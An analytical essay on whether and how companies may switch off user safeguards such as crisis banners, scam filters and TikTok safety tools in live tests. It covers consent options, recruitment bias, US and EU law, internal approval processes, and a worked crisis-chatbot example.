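Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* recalls a Facebook experiment in which researchers slightly changed the emotional tone of the News Feed for some 700,000 users for one week. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, which many critics found absurd. A company that switches off a safeguard has four main options:

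| Form of consent | What users know beforehand | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | At most, that the company runs tests | Refusing means giving up the product |
| Specific opt-in | What may be off, for how long and with what risk | Few people join, and they are unusual |
| Opt-out | The same, if they read the notice | The company counts silence as agreement |
| Waiver with later notice | Nothing | The notice comes after any harm |

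Terms of service may be enough for a test of button colors. They tell nobody that a suicide safeguard might be missing next Tuesday, so they can't show that anyone accepted that risk. (Whether they satisfy the law is a separate matter.)

A specific opt-in is the only one of the four that clearly respects a person's choice, provided the person understands it. Ensuring that understanding is difficult even in medicine. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a study when told that experts didn't know which treatment was better, even though that uncertainty is what makes the study fair to them. A company eager for volunteers will therefore be tempted to leave discouraging facts out of its invitation.

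An opt-out keeps many more people in the test. It suits components whose absence is unpleasant but not dangerous, such as Nextdoor's filter. The company could notify members that it will turn the filter off for some of them for up to seven days, and offer a switch to keep it on. An opt-out works less well when the risks are more serious, because people in a crisis are probably less likely than others to read a notice about product testing, and so more likely to stay in the test.

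Review boards sometimes let researchers go without consent if the risk is minimal and asking for it would be impracticable. The reason for doing so has to address the risk that the test poses. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of vaccination ads in six countries, for which a university board accepted that consent was unnecessary because the researchers saw only aggregate data. Using only aggregate data protects privacy, but it would not make users safer if a company withheld a crisis safeguard from them.

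When advance notice would spoil a test, researchers can explain it afterwards, as *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests. Companies could easily do this but apparently seldom do. Telling users that the limit on distressing videos had been off for the past week, and offering to clear the resulting watch history, would let them repair some of the damage and complain if they wished, but it would not help a user who had died.

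As a compromise, some medical researchers have tried assigning people to groups first and asking for consent afterwards. The public generally finds this acceptable, according to *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, although the survey's scenarios involved only a common food supplement. In a live ablation, the company would ask the people it had selected for the off group, and anyone who refused would keep the safeguard.

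Asking for consent after the lottery makes the harm harder to detect. To keep the groups comparable, the company must compare everyone it assigned to the off group, including those who refused, with everyone it assigned to the on group. Suppose the harm doubles without the safeguard, but 90% of the off group refuse and keep the safeguard. If those who refuse and those who agree are equally at risk, the off group has only 10% more harm than the on group. By the sample-size formula, detecting a ratio of 1.1 takes about 165 excess harms, compared with 24 for a doubling. A company that wants consent should therefore ask before the lottery and assign only the people who agree.

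### How asking changes the people studied

Asking for consent first also has a drawback, because volunteers aren't typical users. A research project on the 2020 US election, run by Meta and outside academics, invited Facebook users to take part through a message at the top of their feeds. In one of the project's experiments, 193,880 of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation (1.3%) took part (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The volunteers in the control group, whose feeds Meta didn't change, spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user.

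Researchers can correct for some of this bias by giving more weight to volunteers who resemble the people missing from the sample. The election project did so using traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active, but the method can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. If people who feel fragile avoid a test of a crisis safeguard, the weighted sample may have the right mix of ages and habits but include hardly any of the people the safeguard was built for.

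The other obstacle is recruiting enough participants. The test described earlier, for a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people and doubles without the safeguard, needs about 4.7 million. If 1.3% of people accept, the company has to invite about 360 million, more than the population of the United States. A smaller share would probably agree to lose a protection than agreed to fill in surveys about an election. Opt-in consent can work for tests of frequent outcomes, such as how many distressing videos people see, but it rules out most tests of rare injuries.

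People may also behave differently once they know about the test. A volunteer who has read that a scam filter might be off will look harder at suspicious messages. The groups with and without the filter have read the same notice, so comparing them is still fair, but the filter will seem less useful than it is for people who aren't on their guard.

Researchers can measure part of this effect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a study of whether the threat of fact-checking makes state politicians more truthful. Some politicians got a letter warning them about fact-checkers, some got no letter, and some got a neutral letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. Comparing the last two groups shows how knowing they are being studied affects people. A company could similarly keep the safeguard on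 for two groups of users and tell only one group about the test, which exposes nobody to extra risk.

### An experiment that added protection

A company can experiment on users' feeds with their consent, as one study from the election project shows. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) examined pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. For three months around the election, Meta removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users. The other half kept their normal feeds.

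Exposure to the untrustworthy sources fell by about 70%. According to a UTS analysis by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the team tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, political polarization and trust in the media. The team detected no change in any of them, even among the people who had seen the most content from these sources, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

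This test raises about as few ethical concerns as a test of this kind can. Everyone had agreed to take part, and the control group was no worse off than the rest of the public. Since nobody lost a protection, nobody had to justify removing one by claiming equipoise (genuine uncertainty about whether the protection helps).

The finding is narrower than it sounds, and Rizoiu worries that platforms will use it to excuse themselves. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, so anything they missed stayed in the feed. Meta had also introduced 63 emergency measures for all users around the election, and one re-analysis of a related study estimates that these had already cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment measured the effect of removing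 more content while all these measures were on, so it can't show what would happen if Meta took them away.

Average results may also hide effects on the most exposed users. About 23% of US Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources, so most of the public had little exposure to reduce. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but 12 of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and the measurements came from Meta's systems.

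Companies could use this design more often. TikTok, for example, could study its limit on repetitive videos by giving half of a group of adult volunteers a stricter limit and keeping the other half on the present one. If the stricter limit reduces distress, the company has learned something useful without weakening anyone's protection. If it makes no difference, the company still doesn't know whether the present limit works, because the first restriction may provide most of the benefit and a further one very little.

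### People who can't consent

Consent can't do much to protect the people most at risk. Young children can't give it, and teenagers can express a view but may misunderstand what they are agreeing to. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* surveyed adolescent boys and young men about trials of drugs that prevent HIV. Sixty percent believed that the researchers would assign them to whichever group was best for their health, although assignment would be random. A teenager who trusts an app's developers in the same way will assume that they wouldn't switch off anything important.

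Asking parents helps, but a parent can't know everything a child has been watching or typing, and asking for permission may reveal something the child wanted to keep private. It also isn't obvious that parents should be able to accept a serious risk for a child so that a company can learn about engagement. It is simplest to leave minors out of any test that removes a protection. This has a serious drawback, because a safeguard for teenagers may work differently on adults, and companies would then know least about the users who most need protection. They can still run offline ablations, or offer families additional protection and study its effect.

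People in crisis may be adults with the right to decide for themselves, but the moment when a crisis banner would appear is the worst time to ask whether they would mind not seeing it. A company could ask everyone months earlier, when most are well. But someone who agreed then may feel very differently later, so the agreement should lapse and the banner should appear as soon as the system detects serious distress. The company would then learn little about the cases that matter most, just as it would if it left vulnerable people out altogether.

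People outside the product have no say in the test. When a company switches off a fraud filter, its customers can consent to a riskier chatbot, but they can't consent on behalf of the people who will receive the scam messages. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* notes that political scientists have run experiments on people without their knowledge since at least the 1920s, when one randomly chose districts in Chicago to receive information about voter registration and encouragement to vote. But losing one's savings is a far more serious harm than getting an unwanted letter about voting. For components that protect outsiders from serious harm, a company should use simulations and shadow mode, even if all its users have agreed to a live test.

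## Legal duties and approval before launch

No US federal law deals specifically with live ablation. Whether a company may switch off a safeguard for some users depends on rules written for medical research, advertising and online publishing, and on a few newer laws that require particular safeguards. The newer laws are the most likely to forbid a test outright.

### Rules on human research

In the US, the requirement to get ethical approval for experiments on people comes mainly from the Common Rule, a federal regulation that calls for review by an independent board and, normally, informed consent. The rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports, so a company that pays for a test on its own users is usually outside it, even if the test involves millions of them. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a company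 can argue that it only wanted to learn about its own app.

The rule doesn't always apply to a study with a university partner. A Cornell University professor co-wrote the paper on Facebook's experiment with the emotional tone of the News Feed. Cornell's review board concluded that it didn't need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and the professor saw only the results.

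There are exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules for trials of medical devices, whoever pays for them, and these could cover a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression. Maryland requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules, even if they receive no federal money. As written, this law could cover a product test with users in Maryland, though the state doesn't appear to have used it against one.

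### Deception and unfairness

New York is suing TikTok under consumer-protection statutes. According to the trial court's order in *People v TikTok Inc* (New York Supreme Court, 2026), these include Executive Law § 63(12), which lets the attorney general act against repeated fraud or illegality in business. The state's main complaint about TikTok's tests is that they contradicted what the company told the public. The Straits Times reports New York's claim that TikTok assured users that safety was a top priority while knowingly keeping safety tools from some of them. A company that openly told users some accounts would lack a tool would be much harder to sue on this theory.

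TikTok denies the allegations. On 28 May 2025, a judge refused its request to dismiss the case (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025), and TikTok appealed. *NY TikTok Addiction Case Hinges on State’s Standing to Sue* (Bloomberg Government) describes a dispute over whether the state may bring the case. Five appeal judges voiced doubts about TikTok's arguments at a hearing on 8 April 2026, according to *NY Panel Skeptical Of TikTok Bid To Ax AG's Addiction Suit* (Runyeon, 2026). New York added its claims about the tests after these events, so the ruling and the judges' doubts don't concern those claims.

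A Texas judge ruled that TikTok broke state law by misleading consumers about its moderation and about how well its "restricted mode" works, according to Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content*. The ruling concerns a feature's ordinary performance, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises a safeguard while a tenth of accounts lack it. An appeals court paused the upcoming trial in the TikTok case on 25 November 2026, according to Brewer (2026), in *Texas Appeals Court Delays TikTok Safety Trial*.

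A company can also break consumer law without misleading anyone. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. Users can't avoid a danger they don't know about, so any injury from a secret holdout would probably count as unavoidable. Proving the injury would be harder. The benefits depend on the holdout's purpose, and one that could lead to a better suicide safeguard is easier to defend than one that measures daily use.

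Settlements can add further duties. Alabama's settlement with TikTok, worth up to $300 million, requires changes to the app for teenagers. Meta has agreed with nearly every state to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion, and Carville and Mekelburg report that $5.3 billion of this depends on TikTok and Snap making similar commitments. A company that later withheld a promised change from a group of teenagers could breach its settlement.

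### Section 230 and the Nasca family's suit

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Chase Nasca's parents sued TikTok in March 2023 on twelve claims, including defective design, negligence and wrongful death. The trial court dismissed their case in an order dated 14 April 2025, according to *Nasca v ByteDance Ltd* (2025), a decision of the Appellate Division, Second Department.

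In the case covered by *TikTok Defeats Lawsuit Over User’s Suicide* (Goldman, 2025), the user's parents said their case was about TikTok's own product, but the judge found that every claim rested on how its algorithms choose which videos to show. He treated that choice as a publisher's editorial work, which Section 230 protects. Newsday reports that he saw no need to rule on TikTok's other defenses, including its argument about what caused the death. The family's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to The Next Web.

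The judge ruled more than a year before the backtest became public, and he didn't know that TikTok had built a safeguard against the harmful videos it recommended and left it off for this user. The family could argue that running an experiment is TikTok's own conduct, whatever its users posted. TikTok could reply that the safeguard is itself a rule about which videos to recommend, so leaving it off is an editorial choice too. The new facts may not help in this appeal, because appeal courts normally rely on the evidence the trial judge had.

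Other New York judges have been more receptive to such claims. Zackery Nazario, who was 15, died riding on top of a subway train, and his mother blames videos that TikTok and Instagram showed him. A Manhattan court let most of her case proceed because she alleged that the companies had targeted her son because of his age and flooded him with videos he hadn't looked for. Goldman (2025), in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit Proceeds Against TikTok and Instagram*, thinks the ruling is wrong because promoting a video is as much an editorial decision as displaying it. According to amNewYork's *After a teen’s subway surfing death, appeals panel debates courts’ role*, one appeal judge asked whether companies' freedom to use algorithms should exclude targeting minors.

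The argument that worked for Nazario's mother may fit Chase Nasca's case less well. *The Headline Shook Me*, by the newsletter author nooneplannedthis, reprints Bloomberg's original article on the backtest. According to that article, TikTok believes Nasca's searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness probably led the algorithm to keep sending him such videos. His parents' lawsuit instead describes searches for Batman, kitchen hacks and workouts.

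On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court voted four to three to dismiss claims against social media companies over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the majority left the Section 230 question open for Meta, Google and several others. According to The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, the majority found that the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies designed their platforms. Judge Caitlin Halligan wrote separately that users directly harmed by a design might have a claim, unlike people harmed by what those users do next. If other judges adopt her distinction, a user whose crisis safeguard was off would have a better chance in court than a stranger who lost money because a fraud filter was off.

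A company may have to hand over internal records in a lawsuit even if it eventually wins. On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". The decision allows a consolidated proceeding with more than 3,000 pending cases to continue (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*).

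### European rules

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for testing AI on real people. Article 60 lets a developer test certain high-risk systems outside the laboratory before they go on the market, on conditions that include these:

- A national authority has to approve the plan, although 30 days of silence can count as approval.
- The test may last six months at most, with one possible extension of six more.
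- The developer has to protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.
- Qualified people have to oversee the test, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The developer has to report serious incidents, and fix the problem immediately or stop.

Article 61 requires informed consent beforehand, with limited exceptions for law enforcement. Participants must know the test's purpose, expected length and any possible inconvenience, and can leave at any time without giving a reason.

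These two articles wouldn't have covered the backtest even if TikTok had run it in Europe today, because they apply to systems on a list of high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out. The articles also concern tests before a product goes on sale, whereas a live ablation usually happens afterwards. They would matter to a company that tested a new hiring tool on real applicants with its bias check switched off for half of them. Both articles apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but an amending law has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

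The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more relevant to a video feed. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess serious risks every year, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. Platforms must also assess these risks before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on them, and must keep the supporting documents for three years. Regulators can ask a platform to explain how it tests its algorithms, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

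In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards and later promised not to bring them back. The DSA's wording leaves room for a company to argue that withholding a safeguard from some users isn't a new function, but that argument would be risky if the company had listed the safeguard among its measures against a known risk. The DSA does include testing algorithms among the ways to reduce risk.

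### Safeguards that the law requires for everyone

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires AI companions to detect when users express such thoughts and refer them to help.

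If a company switches off that referral for 10% of users, someone in the off group who talks about suicide won't get the help that both laws require. Both laws tie the referral to the individual user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and neither makes an exception for experiments. The company would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that it still maintains a protocol for the service as a whole.

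However, the laws don't require every layer of a chatbot's defenses. If the model's own replies reliably included a helpline number, the company might be able to remove a separate banner and still comply. It would need strong evidence from offline tests first.

The penalties are modest for a large company. In California, a user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 150 people in an off group of 100,000 showed signs of suicidal planning in one week, as OpenAI's estimate implies, and each sued and proved one violation and an injury, the company would owe at least $150,000. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. A lawsuit over a death could cost far more.

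New York will soon have a comparable rule for feeds. From 25 January 2027, regulations under the state's SAFE for Kids Act will bar covered platforms from showing personalized feeds to anyone under 18 without parental consent, according to Biometric Update. A platform couldn't lawfully leave a tenth of New York's teenagers on the personalized feed without that consent to measure how much less the others used the app.

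California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding. Since 1 January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company whose framework promises that classifiers will screen every conversation for weapons requests would break the law if it switched them off for 1% of users. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company could reserve the right to run such tests in its framework, but that reservation would be public. A crisis banner normally falls outside SB 53, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

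Congress may add a broader duty. A Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. Carville reports that a Senate committee advanced the bill on 5 August 2026, the day after Bloomberg's article appeared, but that the version the House passed in June omits this duty because of free-speech concerns. Senator Blackburn says the duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. It might still permit some tests, since a company that never checks its safeguards is arguably not taking reasonable care.

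### The senators' questions as an approval record

The law leaves many live ablations neither clearly forbidden nor clearly allowed, so companies need an approval process of their own. The senators' letter of August 2026 is a good starting point. It accepts that testing for effectiveness is common practice, and its 13 questions cover most of what a responsible company would want to know beforehand. Rearranged as a form, they look like this:

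| Entry | What the company writes down before launch |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | The decision that depends on the test |
| Dates | When the test starts and ends |
| Group sizes | The number and share of users in each group, and how the company selects them |
| Minors | How many are in each group, by age, or how the company keeps them out |
| Prior evidence of harm | What the company already knows about the danger the safeguard addresses |
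| Risk assessment | The expected excess harms, both overall and among vulnerable users |
| Metrics | Every outcome it will measure, including use of the app and revenue |
| Approvers | Who approved, reviewed or knew of the test, with their roles and any objections |
| Results | Left blank, with a deadline for reporting the difference between the groups |

The company should add a stopping rule, what it will tell users, and why a safer method such as replay can't answer the question.

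A purpose entry written in 2021 would have settled a disagreement about why TikTok ran the backtest. In the Bloomberg article reprinted by nooneplannedthis, TikTok describes the test as a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, but the company's internal document refers to measuring the effect on daily users. The senators also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or weakened a safety feature after finding that it might reduce engagement. A company can address that concern by recording, before the test, how large a loss of engagement it will accept.

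Two of the senators' questions concern all of TikTok's tests together, so TikTok could not answer them from any single form. If a company runs ten separate tests, each withholding a different safeguard from a random 1% of users, about 9.6% of users will lack at least one, even though each test looks small to the people who approve it. A shared register would show the total and could stop the software from withholding two safeguards from the same person at once.

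The register should also list any harm the company finds. In 2023, Congress asked TikTok to list every case in which A/B testing had harmed users. According to the same article, TikTok named none and replied that its content rules also apply during tests. That reply doesn't answer the question, because the missing safeguard was meant for videos that broke no rules.

Companies have a reason to avoid keeping such records, which can become evidence against them. Court documents described in NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) show that TikTok did not survey its users' ages because it feared having to give the results to the Federal Trade Commission. TikTok says the story relies on "cherry-picked" material. A written risk assessment creates the same problem, since a company that predicted a harm can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. Lawmakers could reduce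 this incentive by making the records compulsory, so that careful companies aren't the only ones whose records can be used against them.

### Who should be able to refuse

Employees often see the danger but may lack the power to stop it. Reagen Maher, who held senior safety and investigations roles at TikTok, testified that she spent months trying to get top executives to act on sexual content involving minors. NPR quotes her telling a colleague that she was fighting "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough". If New York's account is right, TikTok also ran the placebo reset tests despite a product manager's objection.

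Three people outside the product team should each be able to refuse a live ablation of a safeguard against serious harm: the head of the team that runs the safeguard, a clinician or other expert in that harm, and a lawyer. If the safeguard protects people outside the product, the expert should be someone who can represent them, such as a fraud specialist for a scam filter. The lawyer's approval alone isn't enough, because the lawyer's job is to protect the company. If the chief executive overrules a refusal, the record should include the executive's name and reasons.

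Three people with a veto may refuse every test, leaving the company with untested safeguards. When they refuse a test, they should therefore have to give written reasons and suggest a safer way to answer the question. They could also give blanket approval to low-risk tests, such as short delays in hiding mildly rude comments, to leave time for examining the dangerous ones.

### What the company owes afterwards

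When the test ends, the company should restore the safeguard for everyone and confirm that it works on the accounts that lacked it. It should then tell those users which protection was missing and when, offer to clear any history that still shapes their feeds, and give them a person to contact. For a crisis safeguard, a clinician should help write the message, because some recipients may still be in danger.

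The company should also look for harm instead of waiting for complaints. If it finds a death or serious injury in the off group, it should tell the person or the family, even if it can't say whether the test was the cause. US law doesn't generally require this, and the Nasca case shows how little a family may learn when a company isn't required to tell them. According to the article in *The Headline Shook Me*, Arkansas asked a court in June 2026 for permission to question Chase Nasca's father and show him 15 documents, including TikTok's review of his son's account. TikTok objected that the father had never seen the documents and that they contained confidential internal discussions, and the judge sided with TikTok.

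The Declaration of Helsinki sets a higher standard for medical research, calling for treatment and compensation for people who are harmed by taking part in a study. A company could set money aside for this before a test. If the amount needed to cover the expected harm looks alarming, that is a good reason not to run the test.

### A crisis classifier, from proposal to decision

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot with 2 million weekly users in the US. Its classifier detects talk of suicide and shows a banner with a helpline number. Users complain that the banner also appears when they discuss sad songs, so the product team proposes turning the classifier off for a random 10% of users for four weeks. The team wants to know whether the banner prevents self-harm and whether it drives people away.

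The lawyer objects that the test would break the law in California and New York, so the team offers to leave out users in those states. That solves only part of the problem, because SB 243 requires the company to publish its protocol online, where users everywhere can read that the chatbot refers people in crisis to help. The clinician adds that a suicidal person in Ohio needs the banner as much as one in California or New York.

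Suppose that serious harm affects 1 in 100,000 users over the four weeks with the banner, and 2 in 100,000 without it. The off group of 200,000 could expect four cases instead of two, an excess of two. With nine protected users for every unprotected one, detecting a doubling would take about 17 excess cases, by the formula used earlier. The company would be risking two people's lives or health for a test that almost certainly couldn't answer the company's question.

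The head of safety points out that the complaints are about false alarms, which staff can count by reading a sample of flagged conversations with the classifier still on. The team does need real users to find out which of two banners leads more people to seek help. The current banner shows only a telephone number, and a new design would add a button that opens a text chat with a counselor.

If 10% of flagged users contact the helpline now, and the company wants to detect a rise to 15%, each group needs

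n = 7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683 people

or about 1,370 in total. By OpenAI's estimate, around 3,000 of the company's users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week, so even without minors it should have enough people within seven days.

| Entry | First proposal | Revised proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does the classifier prevent harm, and does the banner drive people away? | Which banner leads more people to contact a helpline? |
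| Users with no banner | 200,000 | None |
| Length | Four weeks | Seven days |
| Minors | Included | Left out, and keep the present banner |
| Main measure | Reported self-harm and daily use | Contact with the helpline within 24 hours of the first flag |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

The three reviewers attach conditions to their approval. The helpline has to count, without recording names, how many contacts from each banner lead to a real conversation, because people may press a new button by accident. The clinician will read a sample of flagged conversations every day and can return everyone to the current banner without asking the product team.

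This test won't show whether either banner is better than none.
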